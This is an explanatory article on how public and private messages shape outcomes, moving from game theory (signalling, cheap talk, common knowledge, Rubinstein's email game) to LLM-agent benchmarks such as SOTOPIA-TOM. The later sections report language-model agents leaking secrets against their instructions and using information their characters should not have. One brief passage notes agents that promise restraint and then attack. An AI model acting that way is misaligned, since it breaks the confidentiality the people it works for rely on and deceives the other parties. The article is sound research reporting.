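# Public and private communication in multi-agent simulations: how unequal information among agents changes outcomes

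## Private information and common knowledge: the ideas the experiments test

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several agents observe a situation, exchange messages and act. An agent may follow a few fixed rules, or it may be a language model that reads a description of the situation and writes its next move. Researchers use these simulations to study markets, committees, negotiations and games of deception, where participants usually have different information. For example, a seller may know the condition of the goods when the buyer does not, or two committee members may have talked privately without a third knowing. Game theorists worked out much of how unequal information affects behaviour decades before researchers used language models as agents, and the later experiments test their predictions.

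Three traders, Ana, Ben and Cleo, keep stalls on a quay and normally stay shut in winter. Tonight a ship will dock. Its passengers will come ashore only if all three stalls are open, and a trader who opens while another stays shut loses money. The harbourmaster can announce the ship over the loudspeaker on the quay, or he can telephone each trader separately without mentioning the other calls. Either way, all three learn that the ship is coming. After the calls, Ana cannot tell whether Ben and Cleo have heard, so she may well stay at home. After the loudspeaker announcement, she knows that they heard it and that they know she heard it too.

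Private information is something relevant to the outcome that one agent knows and at least one other agent does not. Once the harbourmaster has made his three calls, the ship is no longer private information, since everyone knows of it, but each trader's own call remains private. Game theorists summarize everything an agent privately knows in a label called the agent's type, which John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s. For example, "has had a call" and "has had no call" are two types of Ana. The information structure fully specifies who knows what, and who knows what others know, when each decision is made. In a simulation, the designer builds it out of observations. An observation is the part of the state and message history that the software shows an agent on its turn.

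An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. When agents can be of different types, a strategy specifies an action for each type. Each agent weighs the others' possible types by their probability, updating those probabilities as it observes messages and actions. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. On the quay, all three stalls opening and all three staying shut are both equilibria.

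### When one side knows more

George Akerlof showed in 1970 that private information on one side can destroy a market, using used cars as his example. Suppose that cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, every car would be sold. But only the owners know the quality of their cars. If buyers offer 60, only owners who value their cars at less than 60 accept, so the average car on sale is worth 30 to its owner and 45 to a buyer. A lower offer does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the cars on sale are worth 0.75p to buyers on average, so nobody trades, even though every trade would have left both sides better off.

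The owner of a good car would like to prove that it is good. Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), worked out when an agent can prove such a thing by its actions. In his model low-type workers produce 1 and high-type workers produce 2. Employers cannot see the difference, and competition makes them pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. Before applying, anyone may acquire education. A unit of it costs a low type 1 and a high type 0.5, in effort as much as in money, and it adds nothing at all to output. Now suppose employers believe that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, call it y, is a high type. They pay those workers 2 and the rest 1. Amounts other than 0 and y are wasted money, so each worker compares two options:

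- A low type gets 1 without education and 2 − y with it, and so does without whenever y is above 1.
- A high type gets 1 without education and 2 − 0.5y with it, and so acquires it whenever y is below 2.

Any y between 1 and 2 therefore leads only the high types to study. At y = 1.5, a low type would keep 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while a high type would keep 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying. The employers' belief is then correct, so they have no reason to change it. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which senders with different private information behave differently and so reveal it. Education here is a costly signal, which conveys private information because it costs one type more than the other. If a unit of education cost both types 1, any level high enough to deter the low types would also deter the high types.

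The model has a continuum of such equilibria, as the LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) stress. A high type keeps 1.45 at y = 1.1 but only 1.05 at y = 1.9, although employers learn the same thing in both cases. There may also be a pooling equilibrium, in which all senders behave alike. If half the workers are high types, and employers regard education as meaningless and pay everyone the average, 1.5, then nobody studies and employers never see evidence against their belief. Both types do better than they would if employers could tell them apart, since high types earn more than any separating equilibrium leaves them and low types earn 1.5 instead of 1. David Autor, in his lecture notes *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes from Spence that a free market can produce too much information, because people may spend more on disclosing it than it is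 worth to society.

A sensible employer would ignore a worker who simply says "I am a high type", because low types would say it just as readily. Messages like this, which cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked, are called cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information if speaker and listener want roughly the same thing.

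In a standard version of their model, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener tries to choose a figure as close to that number as possible, but the adviser would like the figure to be 0.1 too high. Exact reports are not stable, because a trusted adviser would always add 0.1 and the listener would learn to subtract it. Coarser reports can be stable. For example, the adviser can say "low" for numbers under 0.3 and "high" for the rest, and the listener can respond with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who has seen exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 the adviser does better with "low" and above it with "high", so neither side has any reason to change. As the adviser's bias grows, the reports become less informative, and from a bias of 0.25 upwards they carry no information. At any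 bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message. Most messages between simulated agents are cheap talk in this sense, and adding a second listener with different interests can make the speaker more or less honest.

### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and hidden messages

In the used-car market and the job market, one side lacked a fact about the world, whereas the traders on the quay all knew the fact but didn't know what the others knew. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. Psychologists tend to call the states between these two "shared knowledge" and count the layers, so second-order shared knowledge means that everyone knows that everyone knows the fact.

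The extra layers can matter even when a public statement repeats what everyone already knows. Two sisters come in from the garden, both with mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's mud but not her own, so both know that at least one forehead is muddy. Their father asks whether either can tell if her own is muddy, and neither can, however often he asks. Then he says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks again. Neither can tell the first time. But each can now reason that if her own forehead were clean, her sister would have seen that and known at once that the mud was on herself. Since her sister didn't answer, both must be muddy, and both say so the next time he asks. They could work this out because the father's statement let each sister know that the other knew at least one of them was muddy.

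A public message is one that every agent in the group receives and knows that all the others receive. A private message goes only to named recipients, and its effect depends partly on whether the other agents know that it was sent. Suppose the harbourmaster speaks to Ana alone. If Cleo sees him take Ana aside, she does not learn what he said, but she learns that Ana knows something, and she can ask about it, wait, or discount whatever Ana proposes next. If Cleo sees nothing, she goes on thinking that the three of them are equally well informed, so when Ana starts unpacking her stock, Cleo takes it for a whim. Ana can also count on Cleo making this mistake. The description of an information structure therefore has to include who sees that a message was sent, as well as who reads it. In a simulation, the designer settles this when writing the software that routes messages, by choosing whether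 Cleo's observation includes a line reporting that Ana received a private message.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Ariel Rubinstein (1989) concluded that, under his assumptions, no number of private messages can replace one public announcement, a result many people find hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through the argument for one set of payoffs, and it is easier to follow with those payoffs halved and the odds made even.

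This example involves only Ana and Ben, not Cleo. A ship comes on half of all nights. If it comes and both traders open, each earns 1. A trader who opens alone, or who opens when there is no ship, loses 2. A trader who stays shut gets 0. Only Ana learns whether a ship is coming. When one is, her computer sends Ben a message, his computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. Each message has a 0.05 probability of being lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each trader sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent. On nights when a ship comes, an average of 19 messages get through before one is lost.

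Opening is worthwhile only if the other is at least two-thirds likely to open, since at that probability a possible gain of 1 balances a possible loss of 2. The argument then proceeds one message at a time.

1. When there is no ship, Ana stays shut, because opening can only lose.
2. Ben's computer has sent nothing. Either there is no ship (probability 0.5) or there is one and Ana's message went missing (0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025). The odds are 95 to 5 that there is no ship. Even if Ana always opened on ship nights, opening would cost Ben 1.86 on average. He stays shut.
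3. Ana's computer has sent one message and no confirmation has come back. Either her message went missing (0.05), or it arrived and Ben's confirmation went missing (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). The first is slightly likelier, at 51 per cent, and in that case Ben is in the position of step 2 and stays shut. At best, then, Ben opens with probability 0.49. Opening would cost Ana at least 0.54 on average, and she stays shut.
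4. Ben's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. Either his confirmation went missing, leaving Ana in the position of step 3, or her next message did. The odds are again 51 to 49, and he stays shut.

Every later step repeats step 4 with higher numbers. After forty messages, Ana and Ben both know there is a ship, and each knows that the other knows, through more levels than anyone could keep in mind, yet both stay at home. A more reliable network does not change this, because the chance that one's partner is a message behind is 1/(2 − ε), where ε is the loss rate. That chance is never below one half, and Ana will go only if it is below one third.

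If the harbourmaster uses the loudspeaker instead, there are no counts to compare and no last message to worry about. If Ana expects Ben to open, she earns 1 by opening. The same is true for Ben, who also heard the announcement and knows that she did. Both staying shut is still an equilibrium, since an announcement cannot force them to trust each other. But both opening is now an equilibrium too, which it never was with any number of private confirmations.

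*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a shorter proof of a related point, that no finite number of delivered messages can guarantee coordination. If some number could, there would be a smallest such number. The sender of the last of those messages cannot tell whether it arrived, so the situation looks the same to the sender as it would with one fewer message delivered, when by assumption it was not yet safe to act. The sender therefore does not act, and the guarantee fails.

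Most people will act without a guarantee, however, and the mail game's pessimistic result depends largely on its exchange of receipts. Suppose Ana's computer sends one message and there are no confirmations. Ana can open on every ship night, and Ben can open whenever he hears from her. On a ship night, Ana then earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, Ben earns 0.95, and neither gains by deviating. Confirmations break this arrangement. Once Ana expects a receipt, she stays at home if none arrives, and Ben, foreseeing this, needs a receipt for his receipt. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* makes a similar case with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. If messages are reliable enough for the given payoffs, the players can reasonably take the risk, even though the state of the game is at most mutual knowledge. With the payoffs above, and a mediator whose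 messages to Ana and Ben go missing independently, the highest acceptable loss rate would be one in three. *Faulty Communication*, by contrast, extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic timing of messages and to more than two players who meet in public but never all together. The number of layers of "I know that you know" therefore predicts rather little by itself, and the outcome can depend on who hears from whom and who waits for a reply.

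### The loudspeaker in the laboratory

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker put the difference between messenger and loudspeaker to people in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments on 1,033 participants, by the count in Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one that depended on the butcher choosing to make hot dogs. Whether hot dogs were worth making varied, and the treatments differed in how the news travelled:

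| Treatment | What the participant knew |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge | The price is good; nothing about what the partner knows |
| Secondary knowledge | The price is good, and the partner knows it |
| Tertiary knowledge | As above, and the partner knows that the participant knows |
| Common knowledge | A loudspeaker announced the price to both |

In *Understanding common knowledge* (Harvard Gazette, 2015), Thomas said that roughly 15 per cent of participants tried to work together under private knowledge, 50 per cent under shared knowledge and 85 per cent under common knowledge. The private-knowledge figure stayed about the same when the researchers varied the payoffs and the number of people involved. Pinker's later account, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, gives about 10 per cent for private knowledge, just under half for both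 kinds of shared knowledge and about 90 per cent for common knowledge.

The loudspeaker result matches theory, but the middle figure is odder. A baker with secondary knowledge knows that the butcher has heard the price, but also that the butcher has not heard that the baker knows. The butcher is therefore in the private-knowledge position, where only about one person in seven tries to cooperate. So the baker should make dinner rolls unless the joint profit is very large, and the same reasoning extends to tertiary knowledge, as in the mail game. Yet half of the participants tried to cooperate, and they made little distinction between the two intermediate treatments. People seem to treat "we both know" as moderate assurance, somewhere between ignorance and an announcement, although by strict reasoning it should provide little more assurance than ignorance.

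Larger groups behave in a similar way. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) reports online experiments with 5,580 people on a threshold public goods game, in which contributions to a common pot pay off only if enough members contribute. In the first experiment, each member of a six-person group had 30 cents, and the pot doubled if the group reached the threshold, which could be as low as two contributors. Participants contributed more when the threshold was common knowledge than when they knew it privately. Their predictions of how many others would contribute, and their confidence in those predictions, statistically accounted for part of the difference. This fits the theory's explanation that a public announcement works by changing what people expect of each other.

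In all these experiments, the researchers told participants explicitly who knew what. Bolander and colleagues instead had people work this out for themselves in a two-person game. The highest payoff required a certain fact to be common knowledge, but the fact could only be shared to some finite depth. Across three experiments with 802 participants, players went for the high payoff even at shallow depths, incurred heavy penalties, and reported being about as certain as they would have been with common knowledge. In follow-up questions and interviews, they said that coordination was guaranteed. Thomas and his colleagues found that people are sensitive to the difference between shared and common knowledge, but this sensitivity may depend on having the difference pointed out.

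A likely reason is that people track only a few layers of belief and otherwise rely on a sense that an event happened in the open, as De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. Their participants read stories in which two characters either witnessed an event together or learned of it in less open ways, and rated how sure they were that each character held beliefs about the other's beliefs. For an event witnessed together, average confidence was 87.7 per cent that the characters knew of the event, and still 72.5 per cent for a belief nested six deep, which hardly anyone can hold in mind. Participants also judged indirectly whether nesting of any depth was justified. For the public event, 63.3 per cent judged that it was. So did 23.3 per cent when one character had learned of the event without the other's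 knowledge, although it plainly was not justified in that case.

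## How a simulator delivers public and private messages: SOTOPIA-TOM

In the experiment with butchers and bakers, the researchers told each participant who knew what. A simulator does the same in code, through the observations it gives each agent. Computer scientists call this arrangement a partially observable stochastic game. It runs over several turns, chance may affect what happens next, and an agent may see only part of the situation.

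### The observation function

The game has agents numbered 1 to n and a state, s, which records everything that is true at a given moment, including facts that no agent has noticed. On each turn, every agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and together these form the joint action a. A transition function T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. After the game moves to a new state s′, a reward function gives each agent its payoff, Rᵢ(s, a), and an observation function Oᵢ(s, a, s′) determines which part of this information agent i sees.

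An agent can base its next action only on its own past observations and actions. If two states produce the same record, the agent cannot tell them apart. Ana had this problem in the electronic mail game, where her screen looked the same whether her message or Ben's confirmation was lost.

Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, split each agent's observation into a part labelled private and a part labelled public, Oᵢ = (Privᵢ, Pub). Every agent receives the same Pub and knows that the others do too. When the harbourmaster uses the loudspeaker, the news of the ship appears only in Pub, and when he makes three telephone calls, it appears only in the private parts. Each trader can tell from the label whether the others are certain to have heard it too. For messages to part of a group, Kovařík and colleagues suggest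 a separate observation for each subset of agents, labelled with its members. A conversation between Ana and Ben is then public to the two of them and absent from Cleo's observation.

A perfect reasoner could deduce everything the labels convey from the rules of the game. But deducing what is common knowledge can be very hard, and a label makes the public part easy to find. A language-model agent needs the labels even more, because it may not know the delivery rules. It can tell that a message went to everyone only if its prompt makes this clear.

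### Routing a message

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, built a simulator with public and private messages in order to test how well language-model agents handle confidential information. "TOM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, want and believe. The agents act in a fixed order, and the software handles each message as follows:

1. An agent chooses to speak, do nothing or leave. If it speaks, it may add a list of recipients.
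2. The software treats a message with an empty list as public and sends it to every agent. If the list contains names, only those agents receive the message.
3. The software copies every action into a complete log, which the researchers use for scoring and no agent sees.
4. It then builds a separate observation for each agent. An action goes into Cleo's observation if it was public, if it named Cleo as a recipient, or if Cleo took it herself. The software leaves out everything else.
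5. It adds the observation to that agent's own history. On the agent's next turn, the prompt contains its role, its private facts and this history.

Suppose that the harbourmaster has telephoned only Ben, and that the three traders then exchange three messages.

| What happens | Ana's history | Ben's history | Cleo's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo asks everyone whether a ship is due | Cleo's question | Cleo's question | Her own question |
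| Ben tells Ana alone that a ship docks at nine | Ben's message, marked private | His own message | Nothing |
| Ana announces to everyone that she will open tonight | Her own announcement | Ana's announcement | Ana's announcement |

Cleo ends up with two entries, while the others have three. As far as she can tell, Ben ignored her question and Ana decided to open for no reason. Step 4 gives her no sign that Ben and Ana have talked, but details of the code can accidentally reveal it. For example, if the simulator normally prints "Ben did nothing" when Ben stays silent, Cleo can infer from the missing line that he did something.

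Step 5 matters because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Apart from what it learned in training, an agent knows only what the software puts in its prompt. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a simulator that fills one block of an otherwise fixed prompt with the past actions of the peers the agent may observe. The block lists the peers the agent is watching, but not those watching it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents share a public log of messages, and each also has a private history of its own actions, messages and reasoning. The public messages are not binding, so an agent can promise restraint and then attack.

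### How private facts escape

YS and colleagues extended the earlier SOTOPIA environment, which built one observation per turn and sent it to both agents. This works with two agents because everything one says is meant for the other. But if a third agent, Cleo, joins Ana and Ben, the same code shows Cleo even Ben's private messages to Ana. A researcher might then blame Ben or Ana for a leak that the simulator caused.

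When a simulator gives a model one complete record that marks who has access to each item, the model often uses information its character should not have. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 480 scenes, each with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, an object and its location. The score was how often a character's reply named the fact from its own scene minus how often it named the fact from the twin, which cancelled out lucky guesses. For private messages the character could not read, the score averaged 72 percentage points across 11 open-weight models. Marking the message itself as unreadable, instead of listing who had access to it, lowered the score by only 3.4 points. Most models used the hidden content even though, when asked outside the role, they could correctly state what the character had perceived.

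Stronger models did much better. Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely used speech that their character could not hear or understand. But rearranging the input raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure for using unheard speech from 0 to 21 points, so a researcher can't safely assume that a model that avoids this leak in one format will avoid it in another. The leak stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character had observed, as steps 4 and 5 do.

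Such filtering is safest when ordinary code does it. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues had models summarize a meeting where people discussed a secret about a colleague who joined late. One model sorted the events into private and public, and another wrote the summary without seeing the transcript. With Llama 3.1 70B, 20.5% of summaries gave away the secret when the writing model received everything with the private parts labelled, and 0.5% did when it received only the public parts. But 47% of the summaries then left out public information, up from 28%. With GPT-4o, the share that gave away the secret rose from 6% to 12%, although the margins of error overlap. This is probably because when the sorting model mistook a secret for public information, the writing model received it without a warning. A message router does not have to make this judgement, because it sorts messages by address,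 not content.

However, a router cannot stop Ana from repeating what Ben told her. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. The overall leakage rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but disclosure to agents outside the original pair rose from 0% with two agents, when there is nobody else to tell, to as much as 52.2% with more. Ordinary cooperation can therefore often carry a fact past the person it was meant for. Researchers can also miss leaks if they check only final outputs. In *AgentLeak* (2026), which covers 4,979 runs with five models, 57.8% of internal communications contained a privacy violation, against 27.2% of final outputs, and checking only the outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations.

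### One model writing every part

Some early simulations with language models avoided routing messages by having one model write the whole conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of simulating two characters with private goals and secrets. In the "script" version, one model saw everything and wrote both parts. In the "agents" version, each character had its own model call and saw only its own information. The "mindreaders" version kept the separate calls but showed each character the other's goals and secrets. The study ran 450 conversations for each model in each version, and GPT-4 scored how far the characters achieved their goals on a scale from 0 to 10.

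| Model | Agents | Mindreaders | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

The results for two tasks help explain the gap. In one, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The single author had both lists of friends, so on average it named the mutual friend 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separate agents. Mindreaders did about as well as the single author on this task, which suggests that access to the other stranger's information made the difference.

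The other task was haggling over a second-hand item. The script ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. Mindreaders scored significantly lower than the script, so knowledge alone does not explain the difference. A single author also tends to bring its two characters to an agreement, while separate agents often walk away. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and then had it play separate agents, the sale rate rose to 93%, but the model barely improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned the scripts' agreeable style, but their other method required seeing both lists, which a separate agent could not do.

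The models in this study are old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. The script method is still flawed, because one model with access to every secret isn't simulating people who lack them. This flaw can be hard to spot in a published paper. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known simulated town, published in 2023, to find that its initial version used the script method. They proposed that researchers publish a "simulation card" that includes what information each agent can see.

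All the agents in a SOTOPIA-TOM conversation run on the same model, which is not a problem in itself as long as each agent has its own prompt. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that a single model in one continuous conversation, changing roles as it goes, can exactly reproduce the output of a team of agents, often at lower cost. The proof assumes that all the agents run on the same model and see the same history, and private messages violate the second assumption.

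### What SOTOPIA-TOM measures

The benchmark has 160 workplace scenarios, 20 from each of eight sectors such as healthcare, finance and defence. Each scenario has three to five agents. In one, a manager, a human-resources officer and a finance officer plan redundancies, and the human-resources officer must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. Each agent starts with private facts, some of which it may share with everyone, some only by direct message, and some not at all. In hidden-profile tasks, by contrast, the group does best if every fact is shared. Each agent also has an objective that requires facts from the others, and a guide to which role knows about which subject.

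GPT-5.2 wrote the scenarios from examples that the researchers had prepared, and in a second pass it corrected inconsistencies, such as an agent needing a fact that nobody was allowed to share. Human reviewers then found four errors in the 160 and fixed them. A conversation lasts at most 60 turns and produces four scores between 0 and 1:

- Disclosure (D) is the share of facts that the agents handled as instructed, passing on the shareable ones through the right channel and keeping the others back.
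- Inquiry (I) is the share of needed facts that the agents actually asked for, from the right colleague and through the right channel. Hearing a fact without asking does not count.
- Violations (V) is the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts in the scenario, up to a maximum of 1. A leak is serious if an agent reveals a secret publicly or lets a fact reach an agent that must not have it. Leaking the same fact twice counts as two violations.
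- Efficiency (E) is 1 if the agents receive the facts they need in the first round, and falls towards 0 the later the facts arrive.

The composite score is the geometric mean of the four, with violations reversed so that higher is better:

(D × I × (1 − V) × E)^(1/4)

The formula multiplies the scores, so a zero on any of them makes the composite zero. An agent that leaks everything or achieves nothing therefore gets zero, however well it does otherwise. YS and colleagues calculate the composite for each scenario before averaging, which lowers the result when some conversations fail completely. GPT-4o's average scores without special prompting would give a composite of about 0.31 if put straight into the formula, but its reported composite is 0.15.

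The best of the six models, GPT-5, reached 62% with additional prompting and 53% without. It was weakest at asking questions. With the additional prompting, it scored 0.99 on efficiency and 0.78 on disclosure but only 0.29 on inquiry, and no model scored higher than about 0.33 on inquiry under any prompt. In about 80% of the failed cases, the agent never asked for the fact. In the rest, it asked the wrong colleague or used the wrong channel. The instructions listed what each agent could share, but the agents had to work out what they were missing. Agents also exchanged most of their information in the first four rounds, although the average conversation lasted 18.

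Groups of three volunteers did better when they role-played five of the scenarios through the same message system, scoring 84% with no violations and 0.78 on inquiry. They were slower than GPT-5, scoring 0.67 on efficiency. Five scenarios are too few for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that the tasks are feasible and the scoring is not unreasonably strict. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

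### Prompting an agent to track what others believe

One prompting method, ToM-Belief, gives each agent notes on what each colleague knows, does not know, wants, and thinks about the agent. The notes also list what the agent has shared, what it still needs, and any attempts to extract its secrets. An extra model call updates the notes after new messages arrive. With GPT-4o, this method reduced serious leaks from 9.9% to 2.7% according to the paper's abstract, though the results table gives a starting figure of 9.2%. The composite score rose from 15% to 40%.

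To test whether the gains came from thinking about others or just from keeping notes, YS and colleagues limited the notes to the agent's own plans and progress. GPT-4o then scored 33% on the composite, so keeping notes of any kind accounted for most of the improvement. But serious leaks fell only to 7.1%, so most of the reduction in leaks came from tracking what colleagues knew and wanted. This makes sense, because an agent that doesn't know what its listeners already know will find it hard to judge what a remark would give away.

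ToM-Belief helped GPT-5 less than GPT-4o, reducing its leaks only from 8.1% to 7.6%. A simpler checklist, which had the model check each message for secrets before sending it, reduced them to 3.8%. A low leak rate can also mean that the agents hardly spoke. DeepSeek-R1 leaked at a rate of 1.5% without special prompting, but its conversations averaged about four messages, partly because it often broke the required output format or addressed messages to names that did not exist. Such failures lower the composite score, but they reflect the model's ability to operate the message system more than its discretion.

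### What a model can establish as a judge

Ordinary code could do part of the scoring, because the complete log shows who received each message and when. Deciding whether a message disclosed a fact is harder, because agents paraphrase and hint. For example, "the penalty is about a third of the fees" discloses the size of the penalty, but "We should discuss the penalty clause" does not. SOTOPIA-TOM uses GPT-5.2 to make this judgement, giving it every agent's facts and instructions along with the full transcript.

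Two of the researchers checked GPT-5.2's decisions as judge on 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of them correct. Only 82.1% were correct for serious leaks, mostly because GPT-5.2 had flagged messages that mentioned a subject without revealing anything. The judge returns a list of violations for leaks, so checking its decisions exposes false alarms more readily than missed leaks. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 360 transcripts, and the two judges ranked the combinations of model and prompt in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92). This makes it unlikely that GPT-5.2 was simply favouring other OpenAI models.

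These checks support broad comparisons. A drop in leaks from 9.2% to 2.7% would still be evident despite a fair number of false alarms, provided they are about equally common under both prompts. GPT-5's drop from 8.1% to 7.6% is too small to interpret. The judge sees only what the agents wrote, so it can detect that an agent revealed a secret but not whether the agent misunderstood, forgot or ignored its instructions. Showing that people in the same position would have behaved the same way would require a comparison with people.

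An accurate judge can still miss failures it isn't asked to look for. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers and sellers that each had private goals and tools and exchanged only messages. About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, but in 5% to 70% of those, depending on the model and the setting, an agent drifted into its partner's role. For example, a hotel customer began to talk like the hotel. A judge that checked only for completed deals would have rated nearly all of these simulations a success. *Echoing* instead used GPT-4o to detect the drift, and its judgments matched human labels 91.1% of the time on a sample of 150 conversations.

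### Broadcast, one recipient, or one at a time

SOTOPIA-TOM lets the agents choose between channels. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry*, instead varied how a piece of news first reached a group. They took five characters from the simulated town whose code Zhou and colleagues had examined, and ran them on GPT-4o mini for ten rounds. The software sent the news to all five agents in the first round, to only one, or to one more each round until all five had it. The agents could then message each other or add an invented character, such as a police officer, to the group. The news was gossip about other people, a public policy, a legal case, or something in which the agents had a direct stake.

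Across 48 simulations, the agents recruited 304 new characters. They recruited about eight per simulation when a single agent had received the news (42% of all recruits), and between five and six with broadcast (28%) or round-by-round delivery (30%). Agents did not always tell their recruits the news. Of the recruits who received something close to the original message, 87.5% heard news in which the agents had a stake and 12.5% heard about the public policy. None heard the gossip or the legal case.

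A smaller share of agents passed the news on when it arrived round by round than when the software broadcast it. The effect of delivery on how long the news circulated is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues report that it circulated longer after a broadcast but conclude that slower delivery makes it circulate longer. They counted an agent as knowing the news only if a message it received was at least 80% similar to the original by an automatic measure of meaning, so a loose retelling would not have counted.

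The broadcast in this study also differs from a public message in the strict sense. The prompt gave each agent its messages and a list of the characters present, but it had no field for who else had received a message. Unless the news itself made this clear, the five agents could not tell that the others had received it too, even though the software had sent it to all of them at once.

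## One informed speaker and two listeners

The choice between the loudspeaker and the telephone also matters to the speaker. By telephone, the harbourmaster can tell Ana one thing and Ben another, but over the loudspeaker he has to tell them both the same thing. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) works out when this restriction makes a speaker more honest and when less. The messages in its model are cheap talk, so the speaker tells the truth only if he likes what the listeners do when they know it.

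### Five cases

The state of the world is either 1 or 2, and only the speaker knows which. He makes a statement, and Ana and Ben then each choose action 1 or action 2. Each gains by choosing the action that matches the state, and neither cares what the other does.

The speaker's payoff has two parts. If Ana's action matches the state, he gets v₁ in state 1 or v₂ in state 2, and if it doesn't, he gets 0. Ben's action gives him w₁, w₂ or 0 in the same way. The zero is only a reference point, so v₁ measures how much better off the speaker is in state 1 when Ana's action matches the state than when it doesn't. A negative value means he would rather it didn't match.

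Suppose the speaker is alone with Ana and she believes him. He gets v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2 if he tells the truth, and 0 in either state if he lies. He is honest in both states if v₁ and v₂ are both at least 0, and Ana is then right to believe him. If either is negative, he would lie in that state, so she can't rely on anything he says. By the same reasoning, Ben can believe the speaker in private only if w₁ and w₂ are both at least 0.

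In public, one statement reaches both listeners. The truth now gives the speaker v₁ + w₁ in state 1 and v₂ + w₂ in state 2, while a lie misleads both listeners and gives him 0. Honest public talk therefore requires both sums to be at least 0. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases, illustrated here with small numbers:

| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums | Honest to Ana alone | Honest to Ben alone | Honest in public |
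|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Subversion | 3, 3 | −4, 1 | −1, 4 | Yes | No | No |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | No | No | No |

Under mutual discipline, two listeners who could learn nothing separately can learn everything together. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that reports its profits to bond raters and to a union. Suppose Ana rates the bonds, Ben sets the union's wage demand, and state 1 means that profits are high. In private, the firm would always tell Ana that profits are high, to get a good rating, and tell Ben that they are low, to keep his wage demand down. In public, a false claim of high profits would improve the rating by 1 but cost 3 in wages, and a false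 claim of low profits would save 1 in wages but cost 3 through the rating. The firm therefore does best to tell the truth. A politician who addresses liberal and conservative voters in one hall may be in the same position.

Subversion can arise when a firm speaks to investors and to a rival that might enter its market. In either state of the market, the firm gains 3 if investors know the truth. But if the market is good (state 1) and the rival finds out, the firm loses 4. It would therefore publicly describe a good market as bad, so investors can't trust its public statements, though they could have trusted it in private. If the firm lost only 1 from the rival's entry, its total in state 1 would be 3 − 1 = 2, and it would be honest in public. The rival would then learn the truth from a statement meant for investors. Whether a second listener makes the speaker dishonest or learns the truth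 therefore depends on how much the speaker stands to gain or lose from each listener.

The paper also gives letters of recommendation as an example of subversion. A referee may write less frankly if the candidate will read the letter, which is a reason to keep such letters private. Heads of state might only posture if they negotiated entirely in public.

### A third type of speaker

In this model, a speaker who is honest with each listener in private is also honest with both in public. A public lie is the same lie told to Ana and to Ben, and his gain from it is the sum of his gains from lying to each. If he gains nothing by lying to either of them, he therefore gains nothing by lying to both. But a speaker who is honest in public may still lie in private, as in mutual discipline.

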